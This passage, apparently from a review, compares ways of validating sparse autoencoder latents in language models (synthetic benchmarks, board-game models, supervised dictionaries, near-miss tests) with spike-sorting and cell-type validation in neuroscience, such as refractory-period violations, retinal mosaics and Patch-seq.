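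Chanin and Garriga-Alonso included the trees because earlier work had linked them to feature absorption. Suppose that "dog" adds (1, 0) to the activation and "golden retriever" adds (0, 1). Every golden retriever is a dog, so a text about one gives (1, 1), while a text about any other dog gives (1, 0). An SAE with the two true directions needs both latents to rebuild (1, 1), and their activations sum to 2. If the second latent instead points along (0.71, 0.71), it can rebuild (1, 1) alone, with an activation of 1.41. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower with the single latent.

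The "dog" latent then activates for every dog except golden retrievers. A researcher who looks only at texts where it activates will see only dogs, and will probably label it "dog". The mistake shows up only in texts where the latent is inactive. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, an inactive latent doesn't mean the information is absent. Absorption is easy to detect in a known-answer test because the latent has high precision but low recall.

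Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend testing SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they expect SAEs for language models to be too small as well. They paired latents with features one to one and averaged the cosine similarities. They also treated each latent as a detector for its closest feature and calculated an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

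Matryoshka SAEs did best on both measures, with an F1 of about 0.88, even though they reconstructed the activations poorly. Simple classifiers trained with the correct answers averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features. The SAEs therefore missed some information that was easy to read from the activations. Allowing more active latents raised recall but lowered precision, so adjusting their number could not improve both.

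Matching Pursuit SAEs had the opposite problem: they had the best reconstruction but recovered the features poorly. A Matching Pursuit SAE selects latents the way Kilosort4 selects templates, subtracting each one before selecting the next. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536, with fewer dimensions crowding the features more. As crowding increased, the other SAEs explained less of the variance, but Matching Pursuit explained more, while its directions and F1 score got worse. With more overlap between features, more wrong combinations happened to fit. Kilosort4 is probably less prone to this because it has only a few hundred templates and each one covers many readings on several channels.

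Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four SAEs on SynthSAEBench and got a different ranking. TopK came first, with an average similarity of 0.64 at 20 active latents, and Matryoshka came last, with 0.31. The two teams used different settings, and Korznikov and colleagues let several features match the same latent. As in SpikeForest, the winner depends partly on the scoring, so neither ranking is a good guide to which SAE to use on a language model.

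### Checking the usual metrics

On real models, researchers have to judge SAEs by indirect metrics, many of them from a suite called SAEBench. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) uses SynthSAEBench to check whether these metrics improve when feature recovery improves. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the synthetic data and built artificial versions of three metrics.

Sparse probing selects a few latents and trains a classifier to detect a concept from them. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) switches off the latents most relevant to one concept, which should harm a classifier for that concept but not classifiers for related ones. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) trains a classifier on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is male, then switches off the latents linked to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

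The table shows the rank correlation between each metric and the true recovery of directions. A good metric should be close to 1.

| Metric | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4 or 16 latents) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500 latents) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100 or 500 latents) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

The sparse probing figures are for concepts that combine features the SAE had room to learn with features it had no room for. Sparse probing also passed a negative control, because its scores did not rise with recovery when the concepts involved only features the SAE had no room for. But it was bad at telling good SAEs apart. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, although the SAEs' average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

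TPP had no relation to recovery at its standard setting of 10 latents. SCR looks acceptable at that setting, but it ranked 11 of the 35 trained SAEs above an artificial one that contained the true features and activated them perfectly. On Gemma-2-2B, both metrics fell during training when they used 500 latents, as if training made the SAEs worse. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both metrics, which seems right.

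Researchers cannot use synthetic data to test two other popular metrics, automated interpretability and RAVEL, because both need real language and the synthetic features have no meaning. In automated interpretability, one language model describes a latent from examples and another uses the description to predict when the latent will activate. RAVEL uses latents to edit facts in a model, such as the country a city is in. Synthetic data can therefore show whether an SAE finds the right directions, but not whether the usual method of labelling them works.

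### Compiled programs

Researchers can also build a whole network whose workings they know. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) used four compiled programs to test an SAE-based method for finding the parts of a model that carry out a task. The programs reversed a list, sorted a list, sorted a list by item frequency, and calculated what fraction of the earlier items were of a certain kind. The method made no ranking errors in identifying the relevant attention components, the parts that move information between positions.

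This result is only weak evidence about features. The test checked which components had an effect, and did not compare any latent's direction with a variable in the program. The lists had at most six items and each network ran a single program, so the method had little else to confuse that program with. The compiler also determines how a network stores its variables, and a trained network might store them quite differently.

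### Board games

Models trained on games develop their own internal variables, but researchers know a lot about what those variables should represent. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) tested SAEs on two such models, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random Othello games. Both models receive only lists of moves, never the board, but the chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time. Simple classifiers can also read the piece positions from both models' activations, so the models almost certainly keep track of the board.

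Karvonen and colleagues listed every possible fact of the form "there is a white knight on f3". Chess has 768 such facts (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares), and Othello has 128. To score coverage, they found the latent that best detected each fact and averaged the F1 scores. To score board reconstruction, they used 1,000 games to select latents that were at least 95% precise for some fact, then used those latents to fill in the boards of 1,000 other games.

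| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on an untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Classifiers trained with the answers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Reconstruction can be much better than coverage because several latents can together identify a fact that no single latent fully captures. Suppose two latents each activate in a different half of the positions with a white knight on f3, and never otherwise. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67, but together they detect every such knight. A latent for a common arrangement of several pieces has a similar effect. The SAEs thus captured most of the board, but usually without one latent per fact. This is good evidence that their latents reflect something the model represents,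 but much weaker evidence that they divide it up correctly.

The game scores also detected differences that the older metrics missed. Doubling the dictionary from 4,096 to 8,192 latents improved both scores, while the usual measures of reconstruction and sparsity did not improve.

The test's main weakness is that researchers know the board but not how the model represents it. Karvonen and colleagues found that latents usually track whether a piece belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is white or black. They avoided the problem by using only activations from just before White's move. If they had used every move, an SAE that perfectly recovered the model's own variables could have scored badly against a list of white and black pieces. Spike sorters don't have this problem because a paired recording gives the spike times directly.

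SAE results on Othello may also not carry over to language. SAEs rely on few features being active, but *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that an Othello model with 128 dimensions had almost that many dictionary elements active at once in some of its later layers.

### A language model with known units

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model on children's stories and designed it so that they would know its units. Each of its five layers has a block of 8,192 neurons, only eight of which can be active for each word or piece of a word. Each active neuron adds its own fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the block's output. The output is therefore exactly the kind of sum that an SAE is designed to find, and the researchers can read the true vectors from the weights.

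The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer with 8,192 latents, eight active at a time, so a perfect solution was possible. The SAE left only about 4% of the output unexplained, but the average cosine similarity between a true vector and the closest decoder direction was only 0.465, compared with about 0.23 for random directions. Other sparsity levels and other kinds of SAE scored no higher than 0.469.

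A transcoder, which learns to predict a block's output from its input, did considerably better, with an average similarity of 0.709. It still did better even when it selected active latents differently from the model. A transcoder has to match what the block does across many inputs, which probably rules out many dictionaries that fit only the output.

This experiment partly answers the complaint that synthetic data look nothing like language, because the SAEs failed on activations from a model trained on real text. It is less certain that the neurons are the model's true features. A language model's descriptions of 100 neurons predicted when those neurons would activate with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for an ordinary model of similar quality. But some neurons may still mix several features, and the test would count each of those neurons as one true feature. The model is also tiny, and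 its neurons mostly track simple things like word patterns and characters' states.

### Supervised dictionaries

The most realistic of these tests uses an ordinary language model, GPT-2 Small, and a task that researchers understand well. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier work found that the model detects which name appears twice and where, then copies the other name.

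Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, described each sentence by three attributes: the name to be copied, the repeated name and the order of the two. They calculated a vector for each possible value of each attribute. The vector for "the name to copy is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where that is true, minus the average over all sentences. They approximated a sentence's activation by adding the vectors for its three attribute values to the overall average. They call the set of vectors a supervised dictionary because they used the known attributes to build it.

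They first checked the dictionary by replacing activations in key parts of the model with the dictionary's approximations, and the model could still do the task. They could also edit one attribute at a time. To change Mary to Alex, for instance, they subtracted Mary's vector and added Alex's. This edit counted as accurate if the model then gave the same next word as when they inserted the activation from a sentence that contained Alex.

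Makelov and colleagues then tried to make the same edits with SAEs, by removing one latent and adding another. The latents did not have to match the supervised vectors, since another set of latents might work just as well. They also measured how much of the activation each edit removed, to catch SAEs that changed too much. For example, an SAE with a separate latent for every combination of names and order could make any edit by replacing the whole activation, without having separated the attributes.

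ReLU SAEs, the original type, reconstructed the activations well when trained on sentences from the task, but they were much worse at editing than the supervised dictionary. TopK SAEs and gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent is on and how strongly, came close to the supervised dictionary. The ReLU SAEs did worse on both tests when trained on general web text, which is a concern because researchers usually train SAEs on such text.

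Makelov and colleagues also tested an SAE whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values, and it did significantly worse. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) contrasts this result, and the large gap between trained and untrained models in chess, with metrics on which trained and partly random SAEs score about the same. Tests with a known answer seem better than those metrics at detecting whether an SAE has learned anything.

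A supervised dictionary is not ground truth. Makelov and colleagues chose the attributes and call that choice crucial, although the alternatives they tried worked no better. Their dictionary is closer to the expert sorting that SpikeForest used for one group of recordings than to a paired recording. Its advantage over expert sorting is that the edits show the vectors have the expected effect on the model. The approach takes a lot of work for each task, and so far it suits sentences that follow a template. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) takes a similar approach with concepts that pair a word with its grammatical role, such as "see" as the verb. TopK SAEs matched these concepts less well than SAEs trained to represent them.

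### Whether synthetic tests assume their conclusion

Researchers build the hypothesis under test into synthetic data by constructing every artificial activation as a sum of a few fixed directions. If an SAE recovers those directions, this shows that it would work on a model with that structure, but it is no evidence that language models have that structure.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept that their data rest on this assumption, but reply that the test is most useful when SAEs fail it, because an SAE that cannot find features when the assumption is true is unlikely to find them when it may be false. They also conclude that the SAEs, not the hypothesis, are the bottleneck. That conclusion is too strong, since both could be at fault.

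The first part of their reply is sound if the synthetic problem is no harder than the real one, but the test with 3,200 features may be harder. In its 100 dimensions, a feature's nearest neighbour typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35. The similarity in SynthSAEBench is 0.15, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate is about what a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. With less crowding, the three SAEs that failed might have recovered more. Korznikov and colleagues argue that their test was too easy, because real features are correlated. Crowding would make the test harder than the real problem and the lack of correlation would make it easier, so the 7 to 9% should not be read as an estimate for language models.

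### Simulated, paired and hybrid tests in language models

Simulation carries over well from neuroscience. Researchers know every feature in the simulated data, so they can count both missed features and false latents, and an SAE takes only 15 to 20 minutes to train on SynthSAEBench. But people who simulate spikes can copy their shapes from real neurons, and no one has confirmed any language model features that could be copied in the same way. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know how many features a language model has, how strongly the features are correlated or how deep their hierarchies are. They note that their benchmark reproduces several patterns seen with real models, such as the good probing results of Matryoshka SAEs. This is encouraging, though other kinds of synthetic data might reproduce the same patterns.

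Paired recording has no full counterpart in language models, because no second instrument could identify which combinations of a model's activations are features. Researchers can independently check a board position or the name in a sentence, but these facts describe the input and don't measure the model's internal variable. Researchers can read the Sparse Transformer's internal variables directly only because its designers built it to allow this.

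A hybrid recording would be easier to imitate. A researcher could add a chosen direction to a real model's activations on some inputs, train an SAE on the altered activations and check whether a latent matches the direction. As with injected spikes, the background would be real, including the correlations and crowding that synthetic data only approximate. Varying the strength and frequency of the planted feature would show how strong and how common a feature must be for an SAE to find it.

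However, the planted feature would be less realistic than an injected spike. A random direction might be unusually easy or hard to find, because it would have no natural relation to the model's other features. Copying the direction from an existing latent would limit the test to the kind of feature that SAEs already find, just as template libraries limit hybrid recordings. The model would also not use the new feature. The researcher could instead train the model on a task that requires a new feature, but then would not know which direction represents it. Even a successful test would show only that SAEs can find features that are directions, not that the model's own features are directions.

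## Checks against properties the discovery method did not use

Known-answer tests show how often a method succeeds, but not whether a particular unit, cell type or latent in new data is real. To judge that, researchers can check whether a grouping predicts something that wasn't used to make it. Clusters always differ in the measurements that separated them, so those differences aren't evidence that the clusters are real. If cells grouped by gene expression also fire differently, the clustering algorithm can't have produced the match by itself.

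### The refractory period

The refractory period gives spike sorting an unusually good check of this kind. A neuron cannot fire twice within about two to three milliseconds, so if two spikes assigned to the same unit are closer together than that, at least one came from another source.

The number of such violations means little without a baseline. Suppose a unit fires 10 times a second for 1,000 seconds, which gives 10,000 spikes. If the spikes came at random times, the chance of the next one arriving within 2.5 milliseconds would be about 10 × 0.0025, or 2.5%, so about 250 intervals would be that short. If the researcher finds 25, the violation ratio is 25/250, or 0.1.

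This does not mean that 10% of the spikes are in the wrong unit. Two spikes can fall too close together only if they come from different neurons. If a share p of the unit's spikes comes from one other neuron, two spikes picked at random come from different neurons with probability 2p(1 − p). For two neurons that fire steadily and independently, the formula that Vincent and Economo (2024), in *Assessing Cross-Contamination in Spike-Sorted Electrophysiology Data*, derive amounts to:

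violation ratio = 2p(1 − p)

A ratio of 0.1 gives a p of about 5%, or roughly 530 misassigned spikes. Even an equal mixture of two neurons has a ratio of only 0.5.

Many laboratories divide the number of violations by the number of spikes and accept units below some limit between 0.1% and 1%. Vincent and Economo show that this can be badly misleading, because the share of misassigned spikes behind a given percentage of violations depends on the firing rate. When 0.5% of the spikes are violations, about 5% of the spikes are misassigned if the unit fires 20 times a second, but about 50% if it fires three times a second. The percentage of violations also depends on timing, since two neurons that are rarely active together produce few violations even if the sorter has merged them. In one set of simulations, units with the same firing rate and the same percentage of violations had between 13%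 and 36% misassigned spikes.

Units that fire rarely are hard to judge. A unit that fires twice a second for ten minutes has 1,200 spikes, and random timing would produce about six violations. The formula predicts an average of 0.6 violations if 5% of the spikes are misassigned and three if half of them are, so a single recording often cannot distinguish a clean unit from a badly contaminated one. In simulated ten-minute recordings, Vincent and Economo's estimates were typically off by 13 percentage points for single units, but by only about three for the median over 1,000 units. They therefore recommend using violations mainly to judge whole datasets.

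Across 12 public datasets from mice, the median share of misassigned spikes ranged from 3.1% to 50%, with an average of 12.9%. These figures suggest that contamination is common, though they may not describe the data behind published results, because some laboratories may have uploaded their units before cleaning them.

The check stops working if someone uses it to edit the unit. In the example with 25 violations, a researcher could delete the 25 spikes that caused them and bring the ratio to zero, but about 500 misassigned spikes would remain. Kilosort4 has a milder version of this problem. It merges clusters partly by refractory timing, so a low ratio in its units is partly a result of the sorting.

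A low ratio also gives no information about splitting errors, because half of a neuron's spikes will respect the refractory period just as the full set does. *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques* points out that a unit without violations may still contain several neurons.

The length of the refractory period also varies with neuron type and brain region, so the International Brain Laboratory, a group of laboratories that run the same experiments, tests each unit with many lengths. According to *Power Pixels*, which includes this test in its software, the lengths run from 0.5 to 10 milliseconds in steps of 0.25. According to *Reproducibility of in vivo electrophysiological measurements in mice*, a unit passes if, for at least one length, the test gives more than 90% confidence that under 10% of its spikes are misassigned. This avoids rejecting neurons with short refractory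 periods, but each unit gets 39 chances to pass, so the test is probably more lenient than the 90% suggests.

### Missed spikes and other quality scores

Other scores test for missing spikes. One neuron's spikes vary in size, and a histogram of their sizes normally tapers off at both ends. If it stops abruptly at the low end, the smaller spikes probably fell below the detection threshold. An amplitude cutoff score measures how abruptly it stops. In the International Brain Laboratory's version, the bin with the smallest spikes must contain less than a tenth as many spikes as the fullest bin.

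The presence ratio is the share of the recording during which the unit fires. If a researcher divides an hour into minutes and finds spikes in 45 of them, the ratio is 0.75. A low value may mean that the probe moved away from the cell, but the neuron may also have stopped firing. Both scores are less independent of the sorting than the refractory period is, because sorters use spike size to detect and group spikes.

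Magland and colleagues used simulated four-channel recordings from SpikeForest to test how well three common scores predict accuracy. The table shows which scores were related to a unit's true accuracy for each of five sorters.

| Sorter | Signal-to-noise ratio | Firing rate | Violation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronClust | Yes | Weakly | Yes |
| KiloSort | Yes | Yes | No |
| SpyKING CIRCUS | Yes | Yes | No |
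| KiloSort2 | No | Yes | No |
| MountainSort4 | No | Yes | No |

Surprisingly, the violation ratio predicted accuracy for only one sorter, although it has the best theoretical basis. One likely reason is that accuracy also counts missed spikes, which cause no violations. A combination of all three scores predicted accuracy better than any single score. The comparison covers just one simulation, and Magland and colleagues warn that the results depend on the type of recording and on how realistic the simulation is. Still, the comparison suggests that quality thresholds chosen for one sorter may not work for another.

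### Retinal mosaics

Cell types in the retina can be checked in a similar way. *Neuronal Migration and Lamination in the Vertebrate Retina* describes Wässle and Riemann's finding that cones, horizontal cells and ganglion cells (the neurons that send signals from the eye to the brain) in cats and monkeys are evenly spaced among others of their own type. The branches of neighbouring cells of one type often barely overlap, so together they cover the retina like tiles. Researchers call this arrangement a mosaic.

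Cells of the same type are spaced apart, but their positions relative to other types are random, according to *Diversification of multipotential postmitotic mouse retinal ganglion cell precursors into discrete types*. This spacing, called a mosaic, is useful for checking groups that researchers formed by other means. If a group mixes two types, some of its members will lie next to each other. If it contains only part of a type, the mosaic will have holes.

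A simple measure of regularity is the average distance from each cell to its nearest neighbour of the same type, divided by the standard deviation of those distances. This index is about 1.9 for randomly scattered points. An average distance of 100 micrometres with a standard deviation of 20 gives an index of 5, which is far too high to arise by chance in a reasonably large sample.

In *Cell-type specific repertoire of responses to natural scenes*, Kling, Brackbill and colleagues (2025) used mosaics to check 12 types of ganglion cell from macaques. They recorded from 936 cells while showing flickering checkerboards, and grouped the cells by their responses and firing patterns. They then mapped each cell's receptive field, the part of the image it responds to, and confirmed that the fields of each type formed a mosaic. Some mosaics had holes, but the recordings had missed some cells, so a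 hole was not good evidence of a splitting error.

Two of the types, OFF 1 and OFF 2, responded similarly to the checkerboards. Kling and colleagues separated them largely because their receptive fields formed two overlapping mosaics. They then showed the retinas 10,000 natural images, and the two types responded in clearly different ways. This strongly supports the division, because they had not used the responses to natural images to make it.

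The mosaics are weaker evidence here because Kling and colleagues also used them to sort the cells. They also left out cells whose receptive fields did not match the rest of their type, which probably made the types look more uniform than they are.

A regular mosaic is good evidence that a cell type is real, but not every real type has one. AII amacrine cells are a well-established type of retinal interneuron, yet *The mosaic of AII amacrine cell bodies in rat retina* found that their cell bodies are placed no more regularly than random points.

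### Genes, shape and firing in the same cell

In the cortex, researchers can check cell types with Patch-seq, which measures several properties of the same cell. *Multimodal Nature of the Single-cell Primate Brain Atlas* describes the steps. Researchers attach a fine glass pipette to a neuron, record its electrical behaviour and fill it with a dye that later reveals its shape. They then suck out most of the cell's contents, usually including the nucleus, and sequence the RNA to see which genes were active.

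In *Phenotypic variation of transcriptomic cell types in mouse motor cortex*, Scala, Kobak and colleagues (2020) examined whether neurons of different types, defined by gene activity, also differed in shape and firing, which had played no part in defining the types. They recorded from more than 2,000 neurons and sequenced the 1,329 that passed quality control. Another team had already defined 90 types in the same brain area by sequencing other cells. Scala and colleagues used gene activity alone to assign their own cells to these types, which left 1,227 neurons in 77 types.

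Scala and colleagues predicted each neuron's family, a broad group of cell types, from the ten neurons most like it in electrical behaviour. This worked well for most families, although two families of excitatory neurons overlapped strongly. Shape alone separated the inhibitory families less well than electrical behaviour did, and using both worked best.

Within a family, the boundaries between types largely disappeared. In the Vip family of inhibitory neurons, for example, how quickly a cell's voltage responds to current changed gradually from one genetic type to the next. Some types also fell between families. One had gene expression intermediate between the inhibitory Sst and Pvalb families, and its shape and firing were intermediate too.

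Scala and colleagues also compared 200 pairs of types, each pair from the same family. The further apart two types were genetically, the more they differed electrically, with a correlation of 0.60. So the genetic map captures real differences within families, but its boundaries between types often don't correspond to gaps in how the cells behave. A clustering algorithm can arrange cells correctly and still draw somewhat arbitrary boundaries between them.

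Genes that build ion channels, the pores that carry electric current, help determine how a neuron fires. Scala and colleagues could predict 38% of the variation in electrical behaviour from 25 genes chosen from the whole set, and 33% when they allowed only ion channel genes. The check still isn't circular, because the researchers measured genes and firing separately and nothing in the clustering guaranteed that the two would agree.

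Different ways of classifying cells agree more closely in the retina than in the cortex. *Diversification of multipotential postmitotic mouse retinal ganglion cell precursors into discrete types* reports excellent agreement between ganglion cell types defined by genes, structure and physiology, as far as researchers have compared them. So whether cells fall into discrete types seems to depend on the part of the nervous system. Features might likewise be discrete in some parts of a model and continuous in others.

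### Labels chosen from the strongest examples

In automated interpretability, a language model usually labels a latent based on the texts that activate it most. The label's accuracy at predicting activations depends heavily on which other texts the researcher uses to test it.

Suppose a latent's strongest examples are all French recipes. The labels "French text" and "recipes" both describe them. If the researcher tests the label on more French recipes and on random English web pages, both labels will predict the activations well. French news stories and English recipes would show which label is wrong, but the test contains none. The test is circular, even if its examples are new, because the researcher used strong activation to select the evidence both for writing the label and for checking it.

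Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, test labels on near misses, which are sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but do not activate the latent. They report that automatic labels tend to be too broad and that near misses reveal biases in existing labelling methods. Being too broad lowers a label's score only slightly in the usual test, which uses random texts, because few of those texts happen to fit the label.

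The opposite problem is a latent that stays inactive on texts that fit its label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this without using labels. They gave a language model 15 examples that activated a latent, had it write ten similar texts and counted how many activated the latent. They used an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Gemma-2-2B.

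Most latents did well, but of 1,347 latents with very good scores for their labels, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer. To check whether the new texts were unsuitable, Tian and colleagues showed people 62 texts that had failed to activate a latent, mixed with real examples and unrelated texts. People judged 79% of the non-activating texts indistinguishable from the latent's examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it.

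Only about 6% of the well-labelled latents failed in this way, but the true share may well be higher. Tian and colleagues excluded 79% of the latents they sampled because they were rarely active or stopped responding when the text around them was shortened, and the remaining latents were probably simpler than average. The new texts also imitated the old examples, so a "legal language" latent that responds only to contracts could get a perfect score if all its examples were contracts. Sensitivity fell as dictionaries got larger, which fits the finding that larger dictionaries split features more finely.

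The label scores are noisy. Tian and colleagues examined latents with high sensitivity but poor label scores, and most seemed easy to interpret. Chanin likewise found that rescoring the same SAE with a new seed changes most SAEBench metrics more than researchers had assumed.

### Searching for counterexamples to "reasoning" latents

Several research groups have reported latents for reasoning, which they usually find by comparing activations on worked solutions, in which a model writes out its steps, with activations on other text. But worked solutions contain many words like "wait" and "therefore", so a latent that only detects such words would also stand out in this comparison.

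*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains why an SAE might pick up words rather than reasoning. In a simplified model, each reasoning text adds a fixed amount along one "cue" direction and a varying amount spread over many other directions. Suppose the cue has strength 1 and the rest, also of total strength 1, is spread over 100 directions, so that each gets about 0.1. With λ = 0.6, the sparsity penalty subtracts 0.3 from every activation and sets anything smaller to zero. The cue keeps an activation of 0.7, while almost all the other directions drop to zero. The SAE therefore loses most of the reasoning, even though its dictionary contains every direction it needs.

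Ma and colleagues tested real latents in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each combination, they took the 100 latents whose activity differed most between worked solutions and ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the words or phrases most strongly associated with each latent into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the latents became more active.

That range includes small effects. Ma and colleagues also inserted the words in several ways and counted the strongest result, which raises the figures somewhat. In the main experiments, on three models, 23% to 66% of the latents showed a large effect. Even 23% is a serious problem for a method meant to find reasoning.

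Ma and colleagues then examined 248 of the latents that had not responded to inserted words. They used a language model to propose what each latent detected and to write texts intended to show that the latent did not detect reasoning. Some texts contained the suspected pattern but no reasoning, and counted against the latent if they activated it to more than half its maximum. Others paraphrased the latent's strongest reasoning examples, and counted against it if its activation fell below 5% of the maximum. The search stopped after ten rounds, or earlier if it had found three counterexamples of each kind.

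None of the 248 latents passed the checks. Many responded to opening phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given", whether or not any reasoning followed.

This is good evidence against calling these latents reasoning features, but the standard is very strict. A few counterexamples from a determined search don't show how often the label would be wrong on ordinary text. Neuroscientists routinely keep units that may have up to 10% misassigned spikes, but a latent whose label was right 90% of the time would probably fail this test. Running the same search on latents with uncontroversial labels would help show how strict the test is. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that reasoning could be spread over many latents, in which case no test of single latents would find it.

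### Connection weights

An SAE learns from activations at one place in the model, without using the weights that later turn those activations into words. Those weights can therefore provide a separate check. Multiplying a latent's decoder direction by the model's output weights shows which next words the latent makes more likely. If a latent responds to medical statistics but mainly raises the probability of the word "among", the label "medical statistics" describes when the latent is active but not how it affects the output.

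The check works best near the end of the model. For earlier layers, the direct effect on the output may be only a small part of the total, because many layers still process the activation. Researchers also can't use the check if they used the weights to choose the latents. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work that identified reasoning latents partly by how strongly they promoted reasoning words. Latents chosen this way will promote those words, so doing so is no longer evidence that they represent reasoning.

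### Biological labels for latents

Models trained on biological data allow a check against facts from outside the model. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) studied POYO+, a model that predicts what a mouse is seeing from activity in its visual cortex. The training data came from 256 mice bred so that only certain genetic types of neuron produced the fluorescent signal that the microscope recorded. Nobody trained the model to predict the genetic type.

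Freeman and colleagues trained an SAE with 192 latents on the model's 64-dimensional activations. A simple classifier could use the latents to tell which genetic type a recording came from. Freeman and colleagues tested the classifier on sessions left out of its training, so it could not succeed by memorising individual recordings. Some latents responded mainly to VIP neurons or mainly to SST neurons, two types of inhibitory cell.

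Freeman and colleagues then tested a prediction from earlier biology. VIP neurons are known to be more sensitive than SST neurons to the direction in which a pattern moves, and many directions suppress VIP activity. VIP latents should therefore count as evidence against more directions than SST latents do. The prediction held in all eight SAEs they trained from separate starts. This result is better evidence than the classifier alone because they had picked the latents for their link to cell type, not to direction.

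Switching off the SST latents lowered the classifier's accuracy for SST recordings from 0.73 to 0.56 but did not significantly change its accuracy for VIP recordings. The VIP result is more informative, because the latents were chosen on the basis that a classifier relied on them, so a drop in SST accuracy was expected. However, some latents carried information about both types, and accuracy for SST remained above chance.

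The classifier worked slightly better on the model's original activations than on the SAE's latents, so the model already contained the information about cell type. The SAE separated that information into fewer latents. The labels also apply to whole recordings, not to single neurons. VIP and SST recordings may differ in other ways, such as how many cells are visible, and a latent could respond to one of those differences.

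### No refractory period for features

The general principle also applies to AI models, and near misses are probably the most useful of these checks because researchers can apply them to almost any labelled latent. They also take little compute. Ma and colleagues needed about three hours on one graphics processor for each combination of model, layer and dataset.

But near misses test the label more than the latent. If a "reasoning" latent turns out to respond to "Let's break down", the researcher can relabel it, and the new label may be correct. Refractory violations, by contrast, are evidence against the unit itself, whatever the neuron responds to. No known property distinguishes a single feature from a mixture of two in the same way.

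Some subjects have rules that labels can be checked against. In chess, a square can hold only one piece, so latents labelled "white knight on f3" and "black pawn on f3" should never both be active on the same position. If they are, at least one label is wrong. This would be a fair check because the SAE was not trained on the rules of chess. However, it would test only the labels, and ordinary language has few rules this strict.

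Patch-seq may be a better model, because it needs no such law. Researchers could take many pairs of latents and compare the similarity of their activating texts with the similarity of the words they promote, much as Scala and colleagues compared genetic and electrical distances. A strong correlation would suggest that the arrangement of the SAE's latents is meaningful. If the similarities also varied smoothly within a region, with no gaps between groups of latents, the number of latents there would be largely the researcher's choice, as the number of neuron types within a family seems to be.

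## Agreement between methods and between repeated runs

Researchers can also check a component without special knowledge of it by repeating the search and seeing whether it turns up again. Neuroscientists have mainly done this by running different sorters on the same recording, while interpretability researchers have mainly trained the same kind of SAE several times from different random seeds. Rerunning one method is the weaker test because every run shares that method's biases.

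### Six sorters on one recording

*SpikeInterface, a unified framework for spike sorting* compares six sorters, each at its default settings, on a 15-minute recording from a mouse running on a disk and watching visual stimuli. The probe had 246 active channels and passed through the visual cortex, hippocampus and thalamus. Tridesclous found the fewest units (187) and SpyKING CIRCUS the most (628), and the six sorters returned 2,031 units in all.

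Two units counted as the same if their spikes agreed by at least 50%, with spikes matched in a 0.4-millisecond window. All six sorters agreed on only 33 units, and two or more agreed on 263. For most sorters, over half of the units matched none from any other sorter. The matches that did occur were usually close, with around 80% of agreement scores at 0.8 or higher. A recording from another laboratory and one from a retina gave similar results.

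These counts somewhat overstate the disagreement. Each of the 33 units that all six sorters found is counted six times, once per sorter, so together they account for 198 of the 2,031 outputs. Tridesclous found only 187 units, so all six sorters could have agreed on at most 187. Even so, they agreed on only 18% of that maximum.

The researchers could not tell from a real recording which sorter was right, so they ran the same six on their simulated recording of 250 neurons. The sorters returned 1,921 units, and all six agreed on 139. Almost every false unit was found by only one sorter. KiloSort2, for example, detected 245 of the 250 neurons well but also returned 147 false units, only four of which matched a unit from another sorter. Many of its false units had a high signal-to-noise ratio, so comparing sorters revealed errors that this common quality score missed.

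Requiring agreement also removes real neurons. With fewer than four sorters, the rule rejected a substantial share of the real neurons that only one sorter had found. The best pair, KiloSort2 and IronClust, correctly classified 96% of the false units and 95% of the real ones, but a researcher with a new recording would not know in advance which pair was best. Sorters agree more often on neurons with strong spikes, so a consensus rule tends to discard those with weak spikes.

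The simulation probably overstates how well consensus would work on real data. Its background noise was purely random and its neurons fired independently, so little would lead different sorters to make the same error. In real tissue, several sorters could classify the same electrical disturbance as a neuron, or merge the same two similar cells.

### Two human curators

Many laboratories leave the final decision to a person, who looks at each unit's waveforms and spike times and accepts, rejects, splits or merges it. Two experts did this for KiloSort2's output on the mouse recording. Their lists contained 351 different units in total, and 226 of these (64%) were on both lists. Both experts rejected 174 of the 446 units that KiloSort2 returned.

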